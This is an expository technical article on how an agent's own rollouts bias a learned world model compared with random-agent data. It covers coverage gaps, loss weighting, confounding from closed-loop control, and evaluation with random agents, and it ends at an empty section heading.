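# Distribution shift between an agent's own rollouts and random data in learned world models

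## What does an agent's own experience teach a world model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent gets better at a task by acting in an environment and receiving a numerical score for the results. Some agents also learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The agent can try out behaviour inside the model, which is usually safer and uses fewer resources than acting in the environment. The model's training data normally come from the agent itself. An agent that has become good at its task passes through a narrow set of situations and does much the same thing in each, so the model trains mostly on those situations and actions. Researchers often check such a model on data from an agent that acts at random. These data come from the same environment but have a different distribution,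 and the model's predictions on them can be much worse, although in some experiments they were no worse.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, which includes everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$, a number that is higher when the task is going better. A transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. A rollout is a record of the observations, actions and rewards that result from following a policy. Most agents with a world model keep their rollouts in a replay buffer, a large store from which the training procedure draws batches.

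The term "world model" has several meanings, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes. Some researchers use it for structure they find inside networks that have no explicit model. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a separate, learned predictor of how actions change the state. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) writes this predictor as $\hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks an approximation and $s_t$ is a compressed (latent) representation that the network computes from raw observations.

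### The training loss is a weighted average

The visitation distribution of a policy records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, give the standard definition. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Then

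$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^{2}\,p_2(s,a) + \dots\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the distribution add up to 1. Sampling uniformly from a buffer applies no discount, so $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is then the share of recorded steps in which the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$.

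Training a world model means choosing its parameters $\theta$ to make its average error small. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the common loss as an average over some distribution of state-action pairs. When the data come from the agent's own policy, that distribution is $d^{\pi}$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(T(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{T}_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)$$

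$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they agree. Because the agent has no access to $T$, training instead raises the probability that the model assigns to the next states recorded in the buffer. With enough data, this is equivalent to minimizing the divergence. The loss for predicted rewards has the same form, with a squared error in place of the divergence.

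The model's error on each state-action pair is weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. A pair that makes up one step in ten thousand contributes a ten-thousandth of its error to the total, and a pair the policy never visits contributes nothing, however wrong the model is about it.

### The rule stays fixed while the data change

Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the central fact in a sentence: the transition distribution of a Markov decision process does not depend on the policy, whereas the visitation distribution does. The frequency of a complete transition in the data is the product of the two,

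$$d^{\pi}(s,a,s') = d^{\pi}(s,a)\;T(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the policy enters only through the first factor. Ma and colleagues observe that one can divide that factor out again and so recover the same $T$ from any policy's data. This is why one might hope that it makes no difference who collected them. But the division needs a $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ above zero. For a pair the policy never visits, it is zero over zero, and the data leave $T$ undetermined.

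Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, that does not reveal the full state. The correct prediction from the whole history of observations and actions still does not depend on the policy, provided the policy had no other information. But if the model uses a shortened history, the correct prediction can depend on the policy, because what usually follows a given image may depend on how the policy usually reaches it.

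### A corridor

The missing data is easy to count in a small example, a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 100. The action "right" moves the agent one cell up, and "left" moves it one cell down, except in cell 0, where a wall keeps it in place. Reaching cell 100 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The task agent, which is trained to earn that reward, starts in cell 0 and always steps right, so each of its rollouts consists of the same 100 transitions.

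| | In the task agent's data | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | all 101 | none |
| Actions | "right" in cells 0 to 99 | "left" in every cell |
| Transitions | from cell $k$ to cell $k+1$ | from cell $k$ to cell $k-1$; the bump against the wall |
| Order | each cell once, in rising order | any return to an earlier cell |
| Reward | 1 on entering cell 100 | any episode that does not reach cell 100 |

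The agent can act in 100 cells and has two actions in each, so there are 200 state-action pairs. Its data contain 100 of these pairs, each with weight 1/100, and the other 100 have weight zero. A thousand more rollouts would add a thousand copies of the same transitions and leave the weights unchanged.

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions that the model will later receive as inputs. The task agent covers every state in the corridor but only half of the state-action pairs. A map of visited cells, a common way to picture coverage, would not show the missing pairs.

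### Shifts of another kind

An agent can meet unfamiliar data for other reasons. The corridor floor might become slippery, so that "right" sometimes moves the agent two cells. Someone might repaint the walls, which changes the observations but not the movement, or move the reward to cell 50. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by which of five parts of the interaction differs: the starting state, the mechanism that produces observations, the transition dynamics, the reward, or the implementation of the policy (for instance, the numerical precision at which it runs).

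The shift between a task agent's data and a random agent's data involves none of these, so Wibowo and colleagues do not call it a distributional shift. They reserve that term for a change in one of the five parts and class the gap between a dataset and the states a learned policy visits as a consequence of learning. Clark and colleagues follow the broader usage common in work on learned models and use the term "policy-induced distributional shift".

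If the floor becomes slippery, some of the old records become false, because "right" in cell 7 no longer reliably leads to cell 8. When only the policy changes, every recorded transition remains a true sample of how the environment behaves. The data are incomplete, but the model doesn't need to unlearn any of them.

### How three agents use a world model

Much of the experimental work concerns a few well-known agents, which differ in what their models predict and in how they use the predictions.

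*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each observation into a latent state, predicts the next latent state and the reward, and reconstructs the observation. The policy trains on 15-step trajectories that the model generates from starting points in the replay buffer. It then acts in the environment without looking ahead.

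TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses a model without reconstruction. The model predicts the next latent state, the reward and the value, which is the total discounted reward expected from then on. Before every action, the agent samples several hundred short action sequences, runs each one three steps forward in the model, adds the predicted value at the end, and shifts its sampling towards the best sequences. It carries out only the first action, then plans again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques.

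*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which searches a tree of possible futures much as a chess program does. The nodes of its tree are hidden states of a learned model rather than board positions. For each node, the model predicts the reward, the value and the moves a search would favour, but never an observation.

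All three use their models to predict steps that were never recorded. The two planners do this most directly, because they compare candidate actions, including some the agent may never have taken in that state. MuZero has a partial safeguard. It has no list of legal moves inside its search tree, but Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to give little probability to actions that never occur in its training games. The search therefore stays mostly within what the agent has done before.

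MuZero's model is an example of a value-equivalent model: one trained to predict reward and value rather than observations. Grimm and colleagues give the exact definition. Let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ replaces $v(s)$ by the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted $v$ of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim T}\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

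Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that a model that is value equivalent to the environment can ignore anything irrelevant to the task. In the corridor, it could ignore pictures on the walls.

Value equivalence depends on the set of policies. Suppose the set contains only "always step right". Then the update in each cell involves only the action "right", so a model can be value equivalent to the true corridor no matter which cell it predicts for "left". Grimm and colleagues note that with fewer independent policies than actions, no number of functions can determine what every action does. A value-equivalent model needs to represent less of the environment, but it still depends on the policy in the same way.

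TD-MPC2 falls between MuZero and DreamerV3, because its loss covers the next latent state as well as reward and value. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in turn, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstructing observations.

### Own-policy data are a mixture

The corridor agent follows one fixed policy, and a learning agent does not. It collects some data, updates the model and the policy, collects more with the new policy, and puts everything into the same buffer. "Own-policy data" therefore normally include data from earlier versions of the agent. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, write the resulting distribution after $k$ rounds as an equal mixture of the visitation distributions of all the policies so far:

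$$d^{\mathrm{mix}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The early policies in this sum are close to random. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car learning to drive on a road through rocky ground. At first it steers almost at random and mostly drives over rocks, and those records stay in the buffer after it has learned to keep to the road. They regard modelling those records as a waste of the model's capacity, but the records are useful to anyone who wants a model that also works off the road. Replay buffers can cover a wide range of behaviour. When Hansen and colleagues pooled the buffers of 240 TD-MPC2 agents, they described the behaviour in them as running from random to expert.

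Agents trained on their own data can differ greatly in how much of their early, near-random behaviour stays in the replay buffer, depending on the buffer's size and the length of training. DreamerV3 keeps 5 million steps. On the control benchmarks, where Hafner and colleagues trained it for 500,000 or 1 million steps, the buffer still holds the agent's first steps when training ends. In Minecraft, where training lasted 100 million steps, it holds only the last twentieth. TD-MPC2 keeps 1 million steps, while its longest runs last 14 million. For Atari games, MuZero keeps 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, well under one per cent of a training run of 20 billion frames.

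Skilled agents also keep some randomness on purpose. DreamerV3 picks a uniformly random action 1% of the time. In the corridor, that would mean stepping left about once in 200 moves, or once every two crossings. MuZero samples its moves in proportion to how often its search visited them, and favors the most-visited moves more strongly as training goes on.

When the buffer mixes data from different policies, the model's average error over it may differ from its error on what the agent is doing now. Wang and colleagues tracked both errors for an agent learning simulated locomotion. The visitation distributions of policies from different stages of training overlapped little, and the model's error was higher on fresh data from the current policy than on the data from all the policies so far.

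Some recent agents collect no experience of their own during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that learns the Minecraft diamond task entirely from a fixed dataset. The visitation distribution in the loss therefore comes from the behavior of whoever recorded the data, and the agent has no unskilled early attempts of its own to learn from.

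## Why does a model trained this way fail elsewhere?

The rollouts that an agent collects while doing its task can make a world model inaccurate in three ways. They may contain no examples of some situation. They may contain only a few examples among millions of others, so that a model of limited size gets a lower loss by fitting the common situations and neglecting the rare ones. Or the agent may have chosen its actions so predictably from the state that their effects can't be separated from those of the state, a problem called confounding. These problems often occur together but have different remedies, and more data from the same policy helps with only some of them.

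### Missing coverage

In the corridor, two models that make the same predictions for "right" have the same loss on the task agent's data, even if their predictions for "left" are completely different. A model's predictions for "left" therefore depend on its design and its random initial weights.

Suppose the network receives the cell number and two action inputs, one that equals 1 for "right" and one that equals 1 for "left". In the task agent's data the "left" input is always 0. Plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the "left" input never change. When the model later predicts the result of a step to the left, it uses those weights at their random starting values.

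A model with a single action input, +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", does much better on the same data. It predicts the change of position as a multiple of that input, and it learns from steps to the right that the multiple is 1. It then predicts every step to the left correctly, except the bump against the wall in cell 0. This works because its designers assumed that "left" mirrors "right", which happens to be true in nearly every cell. A gap in coverage therefore does not always cause a large error, which is one reason experiments on the subject disagree.

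Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mismatch between two policies by the largest ratio of their visitation frequencies:

$$c = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{train}}(s,a)}$$

The model's average error on the new policy's data is at most $c$ times its average error on the training distribution. If no state-action pair is more than 100 times as frequent under the new policy as in training, $c$ is at most 100, and an average error of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.1. For a random agent in the corridor, $c$ is infinite because steps to the left have zero probability under the training distribution. A small training error then doesn't guarantee a small error on the random agent's data, although the actual error may still be small, as it is for the model with the mirrored action input.

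The same thing happens in large image models. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) present GameNGen, a neural network that generates the shooting game DOOM frame by frame in response to a player's key presses. They trained it on recordings of a reinforcement-learning agent learning to play. By the end of its training, the agent still had not explored some of the game's locations and interactions, and they report that GameNGen behaves wrongly in those.

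### Uneven weighting

If the data contain every state-action pair and the model can represent the true transition rule, the weights in the loss stop mattering once there is enough data. The true rule has zero error on every pair, so it minimizes the weighted average whatever the weights are. The weights matter when the model can't fit every pair at once.

A crude model of a car might use a single number for how far the car travels in one second at a given throttle. The true distance is 10 metres on the road and 4 metres on rocks. The number that minimizes the average squared error is the average distance in the data, so it depends on how often the car was on the road.

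| Share of data from the road | Best single number | Error on the road | Error on rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.94 m | 0.06 m | 5.94 m |
| 50% | 7 m | 3 m | 3 m |

A model trained on a skilled driver's data is nearly perfect on the road but useless off it. Training on more balanced data halves the error on rocks but makes the error on the road fifty times larger. With a model this simple, broader data involve this tradeoff, so the skilled driver's data are the better choice for anyone who needs the model only for driving on the road.

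Similar compromises appear even in neural networks with millions of parameters. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict the frames of Atari games, a racing game and 3D mazes. When they trained a network to predict many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, it learned the overall movement of objects better but drew the details less sharply. In the game Seaquest, fish appeared in the right places more often but looked blurred. Chiappa and colleagues describe this as a shift of the model's limited resources. They changed the training scheme rather than the data, so the result is evidence that capacity was scarce, but only indirect evidence about the effect of the policy that generates the data.

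Ross and Bagnell split a model's error into two parts. The modelling error is the average error, under the training distribution, of the best model that the chosen design can express. The generalization error is the additional error from fitting the model to only $m$ samples, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the car example, all of the error in the table is modelling error. Real models usually have both, and the generalization error can be large in a state just because the training data contains few samples of it.

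### Confounding

The third cause can leave a model badly wrong even when its design is exactly right and its data are unlimited. Let the state be a single number $x$, such as the distance of a cart from its target, and let the action $u$ be a push. The true system is

$$x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$$

The agent always plays $u = -0.8x$ to bring $x$ to zero. Substituting this into the true rule gives $x' = 0.9x - 0.4x = 0.5x$, so the next state is half the current one in every recorded step.

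Now fit a model of the correct form, $\hat{x}' = ax + bu$. On the agent's data it predicts $(a - 0.8b)\,x$, which is exactly right whenever

$$a - 0.8b = 0.5$$

Infinitely many pairs $(a, b)$ satisfy this equation. They all fit the agent's data perfectly, and they disagree as soon as someone tries a different action:

| $a$ | $b$ | Prediction at $x=1$, $u=-0.8$ (the agent's action) | Prediction at $x=1$, $u=1$ |
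|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 (the true system) | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The model with $b = 0$ leaves out the action and predicts that the halving happens without any push. In the last row's model, the push has the opposite of its real effect.

This is also a gap in coverage, but it is easy to overlook. As the cart moves through its range of positions, the agent's pushes also cover a wide range, so separate plots of the states and actions would both look complete. But $x$ and $u$ never vary separately, so the data lie on a single line in the plane of all state-action pairs. Random disturbances to the cart do not help, because the agent applies the same rule at each new position and the pair stays on the line.

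Testing the model on fresh rollouts from the same agent would not reveal the problem either, because every model in the table would again have zero error.

### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers studied this problem long before the current interest in world models. They call estimating a system's dynamics from data *system identification*, and they call the setup a *closed loop* when a controller chooses the inputs in response to the outputs. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) explains why engineers often have to collect data in a closed loop. A factory may need to keep its controller on for safety or production reasons, and in economic and biological systems the feedback may be part of the system itself.

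The paper by Gustavsson and colleagues contains the cart example in general form, and Pelckmans (2010) gives a simple version in *System Identification, Lecture 8*. If the controller plays $u = -fx$, one can add any number $\delta$ to $b$ and $f\delta$ to $a$ without changing any prediction on the controller's data. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing $f$ does not help. In the cart example, an engineer who knows that $f = 0.8$ can work out which line the pairs $(a,b)$ lie on, but not where on that line the true system is. Knowing $a$ from another source would determine $b$.

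They also show that different systems can produce the same relation between inputs and outputs under a fixed linear controller without noise. An engineer therefore can't generally tell from the data afterwards whether the experiment was informative enough, and needs some prior knowledge of the system's structure.

The same ambiguity appears when the state and the action have many components. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, consider systems of the form $x' = Ax + Bu + w$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $w$ is random noise. If the agent plays $u = Kx$, then for any matrix $\Delta$ of the right size the system with matrices $A - \Delta K$ and $B + \Delta$ behaves identically, because

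$$(A - \Delta K) + (B + \Delta)K = A + BK$$

With $A = 0.9$, $B = 0.5$, $K = -0.8$ and $\Delta = -0.5$, this gives the model that ignores the action.

#### Using more than one controller

One way to remove the ambiguity is to change the controller during the experiment. Suppose an earlier version of the cart's agent pushed more gently and played $u = -0.4x$. Its data show $x' = 0.7x$, which gives a second equation:

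$$a - 0.8b = 0.5, \qquad a - 0.4b = 0.7$$

The only solution is $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.5$, the true system. Pelckmans shows that two such controllers give a unique answer exactly when their gains differ. A replay buffer that still holds rollouts from earlier policies can therefore contain information that data from any single policy would lack. How much it contains depends on how different the policies were. With gains of 0.80 and 0.79, the two equations are almost the same, and a little noise in the data would change the solution a lot.

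Sometimes data from one controller is enough. If the cart's agent reacted one step late, playing $-0.8$ times the previous position, random disturbances would keep the current position and the current push from being perfectly correlated. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for a standard family of linear models with noise. If the controller has enough memory or delay relative to the system, the ordinary noise in the loop makes the data informative. Otherwise, the engineer can add a probing signal to the controller's output.

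#### Persistent excitation

The probing signal has to be varied enough. A signal $d_t$ is *persistently exciting* of order $n$ if no fixed weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero, apart from the trivial sum with all weights zero. As Hu and colleagues write it, the following matrix must be positive definite:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1}\\ \vdots \\ d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1} & \cdots & d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\right] \succ 0$$

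A constant input is persistently exciting of order 1 only, because the difference between consecutive values is always zero. A signal that takes a new random value at every step is persistently exciting of every order. Hu and colleagues prove that a bounded, discrete-valued probing signal of high enough order makes the system identifiable under any controller. The required order depends on the complexity of the system and the controller.

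In the cart example, let the agent play $u = -0.8x + d$, where $d$ is random, has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and does not depend on $x$. Apart from any unpredictable noise in the system, the mean squared error of a model $(a,b)$ is now

$$\big[(0.9-a) - 0.8(0.5-b)\big]^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + (0.5-b)^2\,\sigma^2$$

The first term is zero for every model on the old line, but the second is zero only when $b = 0.5$, which on that line means $a = 0.9$. So any independent action noise, however small, makes the true system the unique best fit.

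A small amount of noise gives only a weak signal, though. With $\sigma = 0.1$, ignoring the action adds 0.0025 to the model's squared error. If the system has random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1, estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 40,000 steps at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 400 at $\sigma = 1$.

Adding noise helps an agent learn a system but worsens its control, and Simchowitz and Foster quantify this conflict for linear systems with quadratic costs. They prove that over $T$ steps, the extra cost of an agent that has to learn the system, compared with the best fixed linear controller, must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. An agent that follows the best policy for its current estimates and adds random noise achieves this rate, so more sophisticated exploration could not improve the rate in this setting. They caution that this method can take exponentially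 long in general reinforcement-learning problems with discrete states and actions.

The classical guarantees for persistent excitation also require the true system to be among the models under consideration, as Ross and Bagnell note. This rarely holds for images or robots. When it doesn't, probing removes the ambiguity, but fitting the model still requires a compromise between frequent and rare states.

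### When the agent's actions are clues

The cart's model receives the full state, but many world models receive only recent camera images, and an action can then carry information about what the images leave out. According to Valevski and colleagues, if a player shoots repeatedly in DOOM, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the agent in the training data usually shot when enemies were present. They offer this as an illustration of how the model's shortcuts can fail, and do not measure how often it happens.

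GameNGen's input is the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of history. The agent that produced its training data also received the game's map. The agent's shots can therefore carry information that is not otherwise in the model's input, and using that information lowers the training loss.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an enemy is about to appear in 20% of a set of moments that look identical to the model. The agent can tell which ones, and shoots in 90% of them but in only 5% of the others. It therefore shoots in 22% of all the moments, and in 18% it shoots and an enemy appears. A model that fits this data perfectly predicts an enemy with probability $0.18/0.22$, or 82%, after a shot. In the real game, a human player who shoots at random in these moments will meet an enemy only 20% of the time, because shooting doesn't affect whether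 one comes.

A little action noise fully corrected the error in the cart example, but it only partly corrects it here. If the agent decided whether to shoot by coin toss half the time and followed its usual policy otherwise, the best-fitting model would still predict an enemy after 39% of shots. The figure would fall to 20% only if all the actions were independent of the hidden information. This may be why GameNGen is open to the error even though its training data include the agent's earliest, random play. Giving the model a longer history, or whatever the agent could see, would also remove the false link.

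Chiappa and colleagues reported a related fault in 2017. Their simulators sometimes predicted an event from a sequence of actions that always accompanied it in the training data, rather than from its real causes. For the Atari games, the data came from a trained agent that replaced its chosen action with a random one 20% of the time, which left many of its habitual sequences intact.

*Bad Habits* (2023) calls these problems policy confounding. A policy influences both what the agent has observed and what it will observe next, so it can create correlations that hold only on the agent's usual paths. In the corridor, the task agent is always in cell 7 after seven steps. A model that receives a step counter could predict the next cell from the counter alone and make no errors on the task agent's data. After one step to the left, every later prediction would be wrong. *Bad Habits* cites earlier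 experiments in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions in this way. Those experiments concern how agents choose actions, but a world model trained on the same rollouts can use the same shortcuts. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the ability to cope with unusual paths through the same environment "out-of-trajectory generalization".

### A study of hallucination and coverage

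*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides the most extensive recent evidence on coverage. Hansen and Wang define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on video from 200 simulated control tasks. The videos include expert, disturbed, random and human behaviour, so they cover a broader range than a single agent's rollouts.

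Like DreamerV3, the model compresses each frame, predicts the next compressed frame and decodes it into an image. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of failure by where they arise.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hallucination | The model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data | Encode and decode a real frame, without predicting anything |
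| Action marginalization | The predicted future hardly depends on the action | Shuffle the actions among examples; the error rises by less than 10% |
| Scene divergence | In Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point | The predicted video is no closer to the truth than a repeated still frame |

The cart model with $b = 0$ is a pure case of action marginalization. Shuffling the actions would not change its error at all.

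Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. As partial evidence, they map four tasks and show that signs of hallucination concentrate where training data are sparse, especially at the edges of the visited region. They also devised three warning signals that need no extra training. One decodes a predicted frame, encodes it again, and measures how much it has changed. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the actual quality of the predicted video was about 0.80 in absolute value.

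Those correlations are between the warning signals and error, so they don't measure coverage directly. The paper's appendix has a more direct comparison, which scores each quantity by how well it separates failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three signals scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Nearest-neighbour distance, a rough measure of how unfamiliar an input is, scored 0.81 for action marginalization and 0.73 for scene divergence. The number of frames recorded for the task scored 0.60 and 0.53. This last result fits the corridor, where a thousand more copies of the same rollout add no coverage. But the amount of movement in the scene, which is not a measure of coverage, scored 0.80 and 0.93, so some failures may have occurred simply because fast scenes are hard to predict.

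Hansen and Wang's experiments with the training data are stronger evidence, because they changed how the data was sampled and observed the result. In the original training set, the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training the model while sampling every task equally often. Video prediction improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, and the model became more sensitive to actions. When they rebalanced the data for only one part of the model, the measure specific to the other part barely moved, so the extra training time does not explain the gain. The rebalancing added no new data, so at least part of the original error must have come from how the tasks were weighted.

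They then adapted the model to ten tasks that were not in its training data, using 50 rollouts per task from different sources, and tested it on expert rollouts and human play. The figures below give the gain in decibels over a baseline that repeats a still frame.

| Source of the 50 rollouts | Tested on expert rollouts | Tested on human play |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.22 | −10.82 |
| Agent that does nothing | −0.09 | +1.41 |
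| Random agent | +1.74 | +3.59 |
| Expert agent | +2.64 | +3.04 |
| Human players | +2.20 | +5.58 |
| All sources combined | +3.41 | +4.63 |

The large improvement over the first row reflects a different kind of shift, because the tasks were new. The other rows use the same environments, so the differences between them are due to policy. Expert data gave better predictions than random data on expert rollouts, but worse ones on human play. Combining all the sources gave the best result on expert rollouts but did worse on human play than human data alone. The number of training steps was fixed, so the combined training used fewer of them on human play. The car model with balanced data similarly lost accuracy on the road.

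Hansen and Wang acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from one size of model in simulated tasks. Changing the data clearly reduced the errors, but it is not known whether a much larger model would have made fewer of them on the same data.

### What more data from the same policy can fix

If a policy never takes an action in some state, another million rollouts will not add an example of it, but if the policy takes the action even rarely, enough rollouts will include a useful number of examples. With DreamerV3's small share of random actions, the corridor agent would have stepped left in every cell after roughly a thousand crossings. That is enough data to learn the effect of each single step, but not enough to observe a long retreat, because the chance that ten given moves in a row all go left is about one in $10^{23}$.

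More data also help with situations that are rare in the training set, as long as the model has the capacity to represent them, because the error from small samples shrinks. They don't remove the compromise in the car example, because with more driving in the same proportions the answer would still be 9.94 metres. A larger model would fix this by using one number for the road and another for rocks. If accuracy on rocks mattered more, giving them more weight would also fix it.

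For the cart, more data from the noiseless policy determine $a - 0.8b$ more precisely but provide no information about $a$ and $b$ separately. A larger model doesn't help either, since the small one already had the correct form. Once the agent adds independent noise to its actions, more data do identify the system, at a rate that depends on the amount of noise. In the shooting example, however, more data from the same policy make the model's estimate converge to the wrong answer, 82%, which is the correct frequency only for the agent that supplied the data.

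## How does a random agent test a world model, and what does it miss?

A random agent ignores its observations when choosing actions, so it soon does things that a skilled agent would avoid. Its rollouts are an easy way to estimate a world model's cross-policy error, which is the model's prediction error on data from a policy other than the one that supplied its training data. The estimate depends a good deal on how the agent samples its actions, where its episodes start and how the researcher scores the predictions.

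### The procedure

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own latent states without any reward. They used three simple simulated machines: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm.

1. Train the model, then freeze its weights.
2. Record new rollouts from the agent that uses the model.
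3. Record the same number of rollouts, of the same length, from a random agent in the same environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.
4. Give the model the start of each rollout and the recorded actions, and let it predict the rest.
5. Compare the predictions with the recording, and compare the errors on the two datasets.

There are two ways to do step 4. To measure one-step error, give the model the real history up to each step and have it predict only the next step. In open-loop prediction, the model receives a real observation only at the start and bases each later prediction on the one before.

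The two errors can differ sharply, even on the task agent's own data. One of the cart models in the previous section, with coefficients $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.0$, had zero one-step error on that data. But in an open-loop test the recorded pushes don't adjust to the model's mistakes, so a slight error in its estimate of the starting position grows by 30% per step, or about 2,600-fold in 30 steps. With the true coefficients, the same error would shrink by 10% per step.

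The own-policy rollouts in step 2 have to be new, because a model may have memorized its training data. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measure error on four sets of rollouts: expert rollouts from the training set, held-out expert rollouts, a random agent's rollouts, and random rollouts in which the colours, shapes and sizes of objects have also changed. A rise in error from the first set to the second would suggest overfitting, and a further rise on the third would suggest an effect of the change in policy. The fourth set also changes the environment, which is a different kind of shift.

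The random agent's behaviour may also appear in the training data, which is worth checking. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWorldModel on 1,000 episodes from an expert and 1,000 from their random agent, so the random test data come from a policy that model was trained on. Replay buffers that still hold an agent's earliest steps cause a milder version of this problem.

### What random actions reveal

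The cart's task agent always pushed with $u = -0.8x$, and a model that ignored the push altogether fitted its data perfectly. A random agent's data would reveal the mistake. If the pushes have mean zero and are independent of the position, the mean squared error of a model with coefficients $a$ and $b$ is

$$(0.9-a)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + (0.5-b)^2\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]$$

Only the true system makes both terms zero.

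Random actions also expose misleading correlations that a model has learned. In the shooting example, the model learned to expect an enemy after most shots. A random agent shoots just as often when no enemy is coming, so its data reveal the error. Test data from a human player or another trained agent might hide it, because their actions may also depend on information the model does not receive.

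### How far a random walker gets

What random actions often fail to do is reach distant states. In the corridor, let $h_k$ be the average number of steps that a random walker needs to get from cell $k$ to cell $k+1$. In cell 0, half its moves bump against the wall, so $h_0 = 2$. In any later cell it moves right half the time. Otherwise it falls back one cell and has to regain that cell before it can advance:

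$$h_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{k-1} + h_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_k = h_{k-1} + 2 = 2(k+1)$$

Adding these up for cells 0 to 99 gives $100 \times 101 = 10{,}100$ steps, or roughly $100^2$. The task agent needs 100.

An episode of 100 random steps ends, on average, between cells 7 and 8. Only four or five episodes in a thousand reach cell 30, and fewer than one in a million reach cell 50. A test with 1,000 such episodes would include tens of thousands of steps to the left, nearly all near the start. The model could be wrong about "left" in cell 80, or about the reward in cell 100, and still get an almost perfect score.

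Longer episodes extend a random agent's reach only slowly, because the time needed grows with the square of the distance. Coverage is usually worse when a task has many dimensions. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses Push-T, a task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers note that simple Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, covers little of the space in this task, so they added an agent that picks random goals and moves towards them.

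### Random agents that range further

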